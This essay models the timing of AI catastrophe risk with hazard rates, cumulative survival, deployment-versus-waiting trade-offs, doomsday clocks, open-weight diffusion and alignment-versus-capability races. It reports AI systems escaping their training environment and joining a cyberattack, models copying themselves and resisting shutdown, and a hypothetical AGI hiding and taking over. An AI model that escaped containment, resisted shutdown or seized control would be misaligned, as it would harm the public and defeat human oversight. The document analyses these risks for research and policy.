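# An AGI doomsday clock: modelling when a misaligned AI is released and how long to wait

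## What a timing model of misaligned AI measures

Timing models of misaligned AI are small mathematical models of the danger that somebody deploys a very powerful AI system, or loses control of one, before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want. The philosophers and economists who build these models try to estimate that danger for a given year, add it up over the years, and work out whether holding a system back for longer improves the odds. Actuaries use the same mathematics for deaths and engineers use it for machine failures, but nobody can estimate the frequency of such an AI release or loss of control by counting, because nobody has ever seen one.

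### The event

Transformative AI is AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That definition concerns effects, so a system could meet it without much resembling a human mind. Two related terms are defined by ability instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far beyond them. People use these terms loosely, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) declines to define either one precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that his argument doesn't depend on where the line between them falls.

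An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended. A misaligned release is the deployment or escape of an AI that pursues other goals and is powerful enough to cause an irreversible global catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and joined a large collective of other AI agents in a cyberattack on the technology firm Hugging Face, which went on for days before the firm raised the alarm. That escape was serious, but it was not a misaligned release in this sense because the world recovered from it.

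The capability threshold is the level of ability above which a misaligned system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A timing model treats it as a single value. Companies set their own thresholds, ideally lower, for when extra caution should start. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have done so, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they share no benchmark. In an older example quoted in the essay *The Problem*, the AI company Anthropic associated its "AI Safety Level 4" with an AI model that can unambiguously copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that this level could arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Such a wide range, for a threshold his own company had defined, shows how uncertain this input to a timing model is.

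### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For example, the hazard rate for death at 105 is the chance that somebody who has just turned 105 dies at that age, which is very large. A newborn's chance of dying at 105 is tiny, because so few people live that long.

Write h(t) for the hazard at time t, and S(t) for the survival probability, the chance that no misaligned release has happened by then. Over a short interval dt, survival shrinks by the fraction h(t)dt of whatever remains:

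dS = −h(t) S(t) dt

Starting from S(0) = 1, the solution is

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the hazard added up from today to date t. Cumulative risk, the chance that the event has happened by date t, is what survival leaves over: 1 − S(t).

If the hazard is a constant 2% a year, a figure used here as an illustration and not a forecast, the cumulative hazard H after t years is 0.02 × t. The other quantities can be calculated from H.

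| Years from now | Added-up hazard H | Survival S | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| 35 | 0.70 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Adding a 2% yearly risk ten times gives 20%, which is a little too high because a release that happened in year three cannot happen again in year seven. Over fifty years, the same shortcut wrongly gives 100%. The probability of release reaches 50% when the cumulative hazard H reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At 0.02 per year, that takes just under 35 years.

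If the hazard is constant and no misaligned AI is released in the first decade, the chance of a release in the second decade is still 18%. Seen from today, the chance of a release in the second decade is only about 15%, because the release may already have happened in the first. A constant hazard is a teaching example, and most modellers let the hazard rise as research accumulates.

The formula can also convert a probability into an annual hazard. If somebody gives a probability p for a period of T years, the equivalent constant hazard is −ln(1 − p)/T. The Korea Times reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, or roughly 0.35% to 0.75% a year. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Common Dreams, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10%, or at least 1.05%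 a year. His minimum is three times the lower end of Hinton's range because it applies the same 10% to ten years instead of thirty. Neither man said that the risk is spread evenly, so these annual rates are only averages.

Other warnings are harder to convert into a hazard rate. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several that include dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. His date is for a jump in capability, not a release. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. He doesn't put a number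 on that chance. If it were 5%, a figure used here only for illustration, the hazard over those six months would be about 10% a year, some ten times Hubinger's floor. Mother Jones adds that most people in the same worried circle still think such extremes are more likely a few years away than a few months, which implies a low hazard now and a much higher one soon.

### Risk while waiting, and risk on the day

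The risk discussed so far builds up over time. Deciding when to deploy an AGI adds a second kind, which is taken all at once. Bostrom explains the difference with a heart patient. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much larger immediate chance of death, but many healthier years follow if it succeeds. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient could die before then.

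The risk that runs for as long as one waits is background risk, or state risk. The one-off chance that deploying the system causes catastrophe is deployment risk, or transition risk. With a constant background hazard b, and a deployment risk p(T) for a system that goes live after T years, the chance of coming through both is

exp(−bT) × (1 − p(T))

Another invented example, which is not a forecast, shows the trade-off between background hazard and deployment risk. If the background hazard is 1% a year and the deployment risk today is 20%, deploying now gives an 80% chance of survival. If everyone waits ten years and safety researchers halve the deployment risk to 10%, the chance of survival is 0.905 × 0.90, or 81.4%, which is only 1.4 percentage points higher. If the researchers reduce the risk only to 15%, the chance of survival is 76.9%, which is lower than if everyone had deployed at the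 start.

Which risks count as background depends on who is deciding. A laboratory deciding whether to launch counts its own launch as deployment risk and a rival's reckless launch as background risk. A government watching both laboratories could count both launches as background risk. The classification also depends on whom the modeller cares about. Bostrom asks what is best for people now alive, so he counts the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Someone who asks only whether humanity survives would leave out nearly all of those deaths, and could choose a different date from Bostrom even if they agreed with him about every fact concerning AI.

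The split between deployment risk and background risk also assumes that somebody launches the AI on a particular day. Bostrom concedes that there may instead be a long series of advances and deployments, but argues that the same structure should still apply. That seems right for the basic tension between waiting and acting. But a company that deploys in fifty small steps spreads the deployment risk over time, which makes it look much like a background risk.

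With these quantities in hand, modellers can ask three things:

1. When does a misaligned release become likely?
2. By when must a usable alignment method exist?
3. How long is it worth waiting before deploying?

Estimating a release date requires only a hazard curve. Setting a deadline for alignment also requires a tolerance for the risk of being too late. At the illustrative hazard of 2% a year, someone who will accept a 10% chance of being too late has a little over five years. How long to wait depends on both kinds of risk, the safety progress rate (the proportion by which deployment risk falls per year of further work), and what the decision-maker is trying to protect.

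### Clocks that measure something else

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the original Doomsday Clock by judgment, without a hazard rate. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin in 1945, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for its cover in 1947. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight partly because that "looked good to [her] eye", according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move them until he died in 1973. Today a board of 18 experts meets twice a year to discuss events and trends, consults colleagues and a group of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and announces a setting each January. The farthest setting from midnight was 17 minutes, in 1991. The closest so far is 85 seconds, which the board chose after weighing nuclear arsenals, climate change, biological threats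 and AI together (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched a clock for AI alone in September 2024. Its midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled AGI", AI acting without human oversight, becomes dangerous to humanity. According to the school's *AI Safety Clock* page, a proprietary dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their own judgement. They consider how sophisticated and autonomous AI systems are, how far they can act on the physical world, and how regulation is developing. IMD (2025) lists the first four readings, and IMD (2026) gives the latest.

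| Date | Minutes to midnight | Among IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | First breakthroughs in AI agents, defence ties |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open-source models, US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | Agents across large firms, weaponisation |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream products, military AI |

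Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* scorns the launch. It calls the countdown a stale Cold War metaphor and says fear of all-powerful AI is hype that distracts from existing harms, such as fake nude images and low pay for the workers who train the models. It adds that serious research supports the Bulletin's clock, whereas IMD has Saudi money through a subsidiary of the NEOM city project. IMD says in its defence that it wants to raise awareness without causing alarm and that pooling data with independent expert opinions improves accuracy. It also says, "we do not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI".

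The funding is worth knowing about, but it doesn't make a reading wrong. The complaint about backing is stronger, because the dashboard is proprietary and IMD's explanation lists the inputs without a formula for turning them into minutes, so outsiders can't recompute a setting to check it for errors. The clock's creator, Michael Wade, has also not always been so modest about it. In his launch article for TIME, he wrote that the clock rests on "hard data" and that, if uncontrolled AGI is on the horizon, "we are now about halfway there". Twenty-nine minutes to midnight is about halfway only on a 60-minute scale, which is taken from the face of a clock. On that scale, the current setting would put the world 70% of the way there.

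Extrapolating from the past movement of IMD's clock gives a worthless date for midnight. The hands moved eleven minutes in the eighteen months to March 2026, and at that pace they would cover the remaining eighteen minutes in about two and a half years, reaching midnight in the late summer of 2028. But the pace was not constant. It fell from about a minute a month over the first five months to a little over half a minute a month, and then to a third of a minute. If minutes were a real unit, danger would be approaching more and more slowly, which is the opposite of what IMD wrote when it announced the moves.

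The Bulletin's minutes have the same problem. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* points out that the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, far from midnight by today's standard. The crisis was over in two weeks, and the editors never meant to track events by the day. But nobody can say how much change in risk the move from 89 to 85 seconds in January 2026 represents either. In The Conversation's *Doomsday clock moves closer to midnight*, Anders Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, wrote that the clock is "not a measurement of time, probability or distance"; he thought it measured how urgent things feel to the people who run it. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking*, the clock can show at most whether an unknown risk has gone up or down from an arbitrary starting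 point.

Even if fewer minutes to midnight always mean a higher hazard, the clock settings only rank hazards and don't give their size. (The minutes can't represent cumulative risk from a fixed start, because cumulative risk never falls and the Bulletin's hands have moved back.) All five readings of IMD's clock between 2024 and 2026 fit a hazard that rose from 0.05% to 0.1% a year as well as one that rose from 5% to 10%, and no further readings could distinguish the two. If the final rate held for ten years, the cumulative risk would be 1% in the first case and 63% in the second.

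IMD contrasts its clock with the "speculative opinions" of individual experts, such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within thirty years without strict regulation. That estimate is speculative, but it is tied to a specific event, period and condition, so anyone can convert it to 0.35% a year and argue about whether that is too high or too low.

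## How accumulating progress raises the yearly risk of a release

Spreading an estimate such as Hinton's evenly over thirty years leaves out the main reason to expect the hazard to rise. As research accumulates, a dangerous system becomes cheaper to build, and more organisations can afford one. To capture this, a modeller has to split the hazard into parts that change at different speeds.

### The parts of the hazard

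The simplest split is

h = N × r × q

where N is the number of actors able to build a system above the capability threshold, r is the number of such systems each actor deploys per year, and q is the chance that any one of those deployments is misaligned. To take invented figures, which are not a forecast, five developers who each deploy two systems a year, with a 0.5% chance of misalignment each time, produce a hazard of 5% a year. Use inside the laboratory has to count as deployment too, since a system can escape before its launch.

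Because the factors multiply, a fall in one can offset a rise in another. If N doubles every year and nothing else changes, the hazard doubles every year. If safety researchers also cut q by 30% a year, the hazard grows by 40% a year and takes about two years to double. If they halve q every year, the hazard stays flat. Halving q every year is hard because q is an average over everyone who deploys, and a newcomer on a small budget may not use the leaders' safety methods.

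### Falling cost

N is zero until somebody can build a dangerous system. Rising spending makes this happen sooner. The compute (amount of calculation) used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Better algorithms then let latecomers reach the same ability with less compute. If the cost falls to a third each year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $333 million next year and about $12 million after four years.

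Estimates of the real rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises ability when the training recipe stays the same, and attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but the results from the three families differ so much that the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

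The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which includes only models that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. This is the right comparison for a latecomer, but the result depends on subjective weights for the different ability levels.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a $1 billion project after four years | Where the rate comes from |
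|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $62.5 million | Low end in the Safety Report |
| 3-fold | $12 million | Low end of the blog post's three estimates |
| 6-fold | $770,000 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues |
| 60-fold | $77 | MIRI |

It is absurd that a billion-dollar system would come to cost $77, so the highest rate is a poor guide over several years. The table also counts only the cost of compute. Cheaper chips would make the price fall faster, while salaries and failed experiments would keep it higher.

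More seriously, small actors may not get the full benefit of these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run and multiplies it by a thousand in a run ten billion times larger. If most progress is like that, the price of a dangerous system falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the algorithms help less as the training budget shrinks. Progress would also slow if the largest developers stopped scaling up.

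To estimate the number of actors, N, from the cost, a modeller also needs to know how many organisations can pay each price. Suppose, for illustration, that N doubles each time the price falls to a third. If the price falls threefold a year, N doubles every year. If it falls sixfold a year, N doubles about every seven months, and if it falls twofold, about every nineteen months.

### Open weights

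A latecomer may not have to pay for training. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anybody can then download, run and modify the model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

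Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. Its *Open-weight models* page gives longer lags for some skills, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an essay that compares public benchmarks with private ones, concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month average nearly eight months.

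Rival closed laboratories are close behind the leader as well. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, a gap of four or five months. So if one company builds a system above the threshold, several others could have one within half a year, and anyone with a few chips could have one within a year, provided that the open developers keep publishing. N would then rise in jumps. In another invented example, five developers each carry a 1% yearly hazard, and after six months open weights allow a hundred groups to modify a similar system, at 0.5% a year each. The cumulative risk for that year is 26%, compared with 4.9% if the weights had stayed private. (If the published model is itself misaligned, publishing it is the release, and the number of later users hardly matters.)

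N is hard to reduce. Barnett calls the release of such weights almost impossible to reverse. He argues that even a company that never publishes them cannot reliably prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

### The arithmetic of a rising hazard

Let today's hazard be h0, and suppose that it doubles every d years:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

The hazard added up from today to date t is

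H(t) = (h0 × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−H(t)), as for a constant hazard. The next table uses a starting hazard of 0.5% and a doubling time of one year. Both are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Years from now | Hazard per year | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk if the hazard stayed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 8% | 10.3% | 2.0% |
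| 5 | 16% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 32% | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 64% | 60.0% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 128% | 84.1% | 3.9% |

A hazard can exceed 100% a year because it is a rate, like a speed. A hazard of 128% a year is about 0.35% a day.

Cumulative risk reaches 10% after about four years and 50% after about 6.6. With a constant hazard of 0.5%, it takes about 21 and 139 years to reach the same levels. Most of the risk comes late. Cumulative risk is 15% two years before the 50% date and 29% one year before it. The model therefore predicts several years without a release, so such a period shouldn't reassure anyone who believes the model.

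To find the date at which cumulative risk reaches a chosen level p, set H(t) equal to −ln(1 − p) and solve for t:

t = d × log₂(1 + ln 2 × (−ln(1 − p)) / (h0 × d))

| Starting hazard | Doubling time | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 year | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.25% | 1 year | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.05% | 1 year | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.5% | 3 years | 7.7 | 15.1 |

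Halving the starting hazard, h0, postpones the 50% date by only about one doubling time, here a year. Even a tenfold error in h0 moves the date by only 3.3 years, because h0 is inside the logarithm. The doubling time multiplies the whole expression, so increasing it from one year to two postpones the 50% date by 4.6 years. If a government permanently closed half the dangerous projects but let the rest multiply as before, it would delay the 50% date by about a year. Slowing the spread of the ability to build such systems would delay it more, but would be hard. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on some AI research, as well as on large training runs.

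The hazard cannot keep doubling forever, because the world has a limited number of organisations. If growth in the main example stopped after four years, at a hazard of 8%, the 50% date would move from 6.6 years to about 11.3 years. The later growth stops, the smaller this effect is, and a ceiling reached in year seven would make hardly any difference.

### Many developers and the most optimistic one

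Suppose that each developer independently has a 1% chance per year of releasing a misaligned AI. With five developers, the chance of at least one release in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With twenty, it rises to 18%, even though each developer's own risk is still 1%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why the developer who goes ahead may also be the one with the worst judgment of the risk. In their model, several people can each take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each person has a chance p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

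P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal curve and the true value lies one standard deviation below zero. One person acting alone goes wrong 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. Even if the group's average opinion is exactly right, the most optimistic member determines the outcome. In one of the paper's historical cases, many people could have imported rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859.

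The unilateralist's curse is strongest for close calls. If the true value of deploying is three standard deviations below zero, the chance of a mistaken deployment is under 3% even with twenty people deciding. But expert estimates of AI risk vary so widely that a very harmful deployment could still look like a close call. The formula h = N × r × q also wrongly treats the decision to deploy as independent of the chance of misalignment. The people readiest to deploy will tend to be those who underestimated the danger, so q will be higher for the systems they deploy than the average for all systems that somebody considered deploying.

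Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as pooling information, holding a majority vote, or leaving the decision to one member of the group. Each actor can also require a wider margin before acting. In their example, where a step is as likely to be good as bad and estimation errors are as large as the usual differences in value, each of two actors should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only on one above 1. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility need not suffer from the curse. That is true in the model, but a developer can set the right margin only if it knows roughly how many others face the same choice and trusts them to be equally careful.

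The best objection comes from history. In the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential, so that a push towards unilateral action did some good. For misaligned AI, a simpler reply is that the historical record contains only mistakes that civilisation survived, because nobody could look back on one that ended it.

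### The vulnerable world

Good intentions become less of a safeguard as more people gain the means to do harm. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

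Bostrom's leading example is a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people, and no deterrent would stop them all. He distinguishes such easy destruction from cases where powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating, cases where many people each add a little to the damage, and accidents that nobody foresaw.

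A misaligned release could follow several of these patterns as costs fall. While only a few laboratories can build a dangerous system, one of them might cause an unforeseen accident, or accept a known risk because a rival might get there first. Once thousands of groups can build one, the situation resembles cheap nuclear weapons, except that carelessness would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom also warns that a cautious first developer helps little if many incautious ones soon follow.

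He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy destruction by only 5 to 10%. Nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology, so halving their number would rarely prevent one. Halving h0 similarly has little effect on the 50% date when growth covers many doublings, because it offsets only one of them.

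Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't include a date or growth rate, so it can't be used to set d. It also covers events less severe than an irreversible catastrophe, including any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the hazard will level off at a tolerable rate by itself.

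### Shared mistakes

The figure of 18% for twenty developers assumes that their failures are independent, which is doubtful. Developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar designs and training methods, so all their systems could have the same undetected flaw. If every failure came from a single shared flaw, the chance of at least one release would be 1% a year, however many developers there were. If half of each developer's risk were shared and the other half independent, the yearly chance for twenty developers would be 10%.

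Shared uncertainty matters even more over time. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy and no developer ever has a misaligned release, or that it is hard and each developer has a 2% chance of one per year. The average is still 1%. Over ten years, twenty independent developers at 1% would give a cumulative risk of 87%, but under this shared uncertainty the figure is 49%, and it can never pass 50%. In this case, years without a misaligned release are reassuring because they are evidence that alignment is easy. How to interpret the simple curve therefore depends on how much of h0 reflects chance and how much reflects ignorance about a fact that is the same for everyone.

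Correlation between systems also has a downside, since a flaw they all share may make them fail together, leaving no trustworthy AI to help contain the ones that escape.

### Defences and survivable releases

The rising curve assumes that nobody gets better at defence. Bostrom allows that some vulnerabilities close when protective technology arrives, so he favours speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. An aligned system deployed first might find security holes, detect rogue copies or help to stop reckless projects. In the main example, if defences begin to work after four years and halve the hazard every year from then on, the total risk over all future time is 20%. If they begin after six years, it is 60%.

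People disagree about whether an early aligned system would reduce the hazard. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that the first aligned AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, and that as they spread, somebody will eventually order one to hide, improve itself and take over. That would be misuse rather than a misaligned release, but it depends on N in the same way. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of such systems under government control for a while, though not indefinitely. A commenter objects that if the first attacker really wins, the first responsible owner could equally well act to prevent all further attacks. Herd answers that such an intervention might still be bloody, and that decent people would hesitate longest. This explains why a defence might come too late, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Herd also has some hope that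 the first owners will agree on a moratorium.

A release also need not be fatal. One respondent to the *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* put the chance that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would disempower humanity above 80%, but thought the first AGI deployed would probably be too weak to do it. Barnett likewise expects that some systems able to copy themselves and resist shutdown could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. Such systems fall below the capability threshold, so counting them in N sets the hazard too high. Even a system above the threshold might fail, or people might stop it in time. If half of all misaligned releases did no irreversible damage, the hazard of catastrophe would be half the hazard of release, and in the main example the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% after 7.6 years instead of 6.6. This assumes that people carry on as before after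 surviving a release. If a near miss led governments to slow the spread of dangerous systems, the doubling time would lengthen and the delay could be much longer.

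## By when alignment must be solved

Alignment enters the hazard formula only as a factor, q, that raises or lowers the risk of each deployment. To set a deadline, a modeller has to estimate when alignment will be solved and compare that date with the date of the first system powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

### Two dates

Capability research brings forward C, the date when AI crosses the capability threshold, while alignment research brings forward A, the date when there is a usable method for aligning a system at that threshold. In the simplest model, catastrophe follows if C comes before A. This model assumes that somebody deploys a dangerous system as soon as one exists, and that an alignment method either works or doesn't.

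The alignment researcher Leo Gao describes this as a race in which each side has its own finish line. He adds that alignment must win for the outcome to be good, but that winning isn't enough, because capability keeps growing afterwards and a method that works on the first dangerous system may fail on a later one. For example, if alignment had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of keeping up with each new generation of systems, it would have only a 59% chance of keeping up with five in a row.

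### Which date comes first

Both dates are uncertain, so each needs a probability distribution. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve, is convenient because it rules out dates in the past and allows very late ones. The figures here are illustrations, not forecasts. Capability has a median of five years from now and a log spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.6, which gives the crossing about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2.7 and 9.1 years from now. Alignment has a median of ten years and a log spread of 0.8, which gives it the same chance of falling between 4.5 and 22 years from now.

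The chance that alignment comes first is

P(A < C) = Φ( ln(m_C / m_A) / s )

s = √(σ_C² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Cσ_A)

where m stands for each median, σ for each log spread and ρ for the correlation between the two logarithms. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. If the dates are independent, ρ is zero, s is exactly 1, and the chance is Φ(−0.693), or 24%. Alignment wins about one race in four even though its median date is twice as far away.

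| Capability median | Alignment median | Correlation | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 0 | 24% |
| 7 years | 10 years | 0 | 36% |
| 7 years | 14 years | 0 | 24% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 0.5 | 17% |
| 5 years | 10 years | −0.5 | 28% |

Delaying the capability median by two years raises the chance of solving alignment in time to 36%, provided that alignment research continues at its old pace. If alignment research can only progress by studying ever stronger models, delaying capability also delays alignment. In the extreme case, where the alignment median rises proportionally, to 14 years, the delay does not improve the chance at all.

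*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the extreme case. It uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends a "safety range" while other AI research advances the capability frontier. When developers race, safety researchers have less time to study the systems at each level of capability, so they learn less before the next level arrives. Much of their work is evaluating and auditing existing models, which takes time however good the models are. A slower pace should therefore help even if alignment research needs strong models to study, though by less than the 36% suggests.

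A positive correlation lowers the chance that the side with the later median arrives first. If a breakthrough halves both waiting times, capability arrives after 2.5 years instead of five and alignment after five instead of ten, so capability still arrives first. Alignment can overtake only if something speeds it up, or slows capability down, without doing the same to the other side. With a correlation of 0.5, more of what affects one side also affects the other, so this happens less often and alignment's chance of arriving first falls from 24% to 17%. If alignment had the earlier median, the same correlation would raise its chance. The correlation could also be negative, since the two sides compete for researchers and chips, and the side with the later median would then arrive first more often.

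Apart Research, an AI safety group, ran a calculation of this kind in 2022. According to its post *Safety timelines*, fourteen people met in London to compare forecasts, and the few who gave a date for solving alignment put it no later than 2037. The group modelled that date as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It then sampled from this distribution and from a public forecast of "weak AGI", and alignment came first in 58.73% of the draws. The two decimal places are unwarranted, and the normal distribution puts about a 7% probability on researchers having solved alignment before 2022. A commenter also objected that the two dates are unlikely to be independent, and the group replied that it only meant to show that such a calculation was possible.

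Gao is particularly worried about one source of correlation, the automation of research. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will do most AI research before any of them can cause a catastrophe. If automation then speeds up capability and alignment work equally, whichever is behind stays behind. Suppose capability needs five more years of work at today's pace and alignment needs ten. After three years, automation makes both ten times faster. The remaining two years of capability work take 0.2 years, and the remaining seven years of alignment work take 0.7, so alignment is six months late instead of five years. To finish at the same time, alignment would have to speed up 35-fold while capability speeds up tenfold.

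Gao considers three ways this could turn out better, but doubts all of them. Automation might help alignment more than capabilities, because capability progress depends on hardware as well as ideas. Companies might assign most of their automated researchers to alignment. Or alignment might be easy. On the second, he points out that companies with most of the world's automated research capacity would have to make the same choice, and those that did would fall behind the rest. He also writes that he isn't very confident in the model.

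### The deadline as an early percentile

The median of C is a bad deadline, because a method that arrives on that date has a 50% chance of being too late. To keep the chance of being late at a chosen level α, alignment has to be ready by the date at which the chance that capability has already crossed its threshold equals α. For a lognormal date this is

t_α = m_C × exp(z_α × σ_C)

where z_α is the point on the standard normal curve with a share α below it. For α = 10%, z is −1.28, and the deadline is 5 × exp(−0.77), or about 2.3 years.

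| Accepted chance of being late | Deadline if the log spread is 0.6 | Deadline if the log spread is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 25% | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 1.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 1% | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |

For anyone who wants a low chance of being late, greater uncertainty about capability brings the deadline for solving alignment forward, even if the median stays the same. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore makes the work more urgent, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to relax.

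The 2.3-year figure assumes a certain completion date, which research projects don't have. If the alignment date has a log spread of 0.8, the combined spread of the two independent dates is 1.0, so the right-hand column also gives the median date that an alignment programme should aim for. To have a 90% chance of finishing first, the programme should aim for a median of 1.4 years. In the example its median is ten years, and its chance of finishing within even 2.3 years is about 3%.

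Developers also need time to turn research into a usable method. If it takes eighteen months to build the method into the leading systems and test it, the research has to be complete in about ten months for the method to be in use within 2.3 years.

In the earlier example of a hazard that doubles every year, the 10% date comes about 60% of the way to the 50% date, compared with 46% here. The median date alone therefore doesn't determine the deadline, which also depends on how likely an early crossing is. That likelihood is harder to estimate than the median because early crossings depend on unusual events, such as an unexpected breakthrough.

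### Froolow's time-dependent model

Froolow, who teaches modelling in health economics, tested how much the order of events changes an estimate of AI risk. He started with a well-known 2021 model by Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to catastrophe. Froolow compares this to a hurdles race with a single runner. The model estimates the chance that the runner clears every hurdle, but not the chance of finishing before anyone else.

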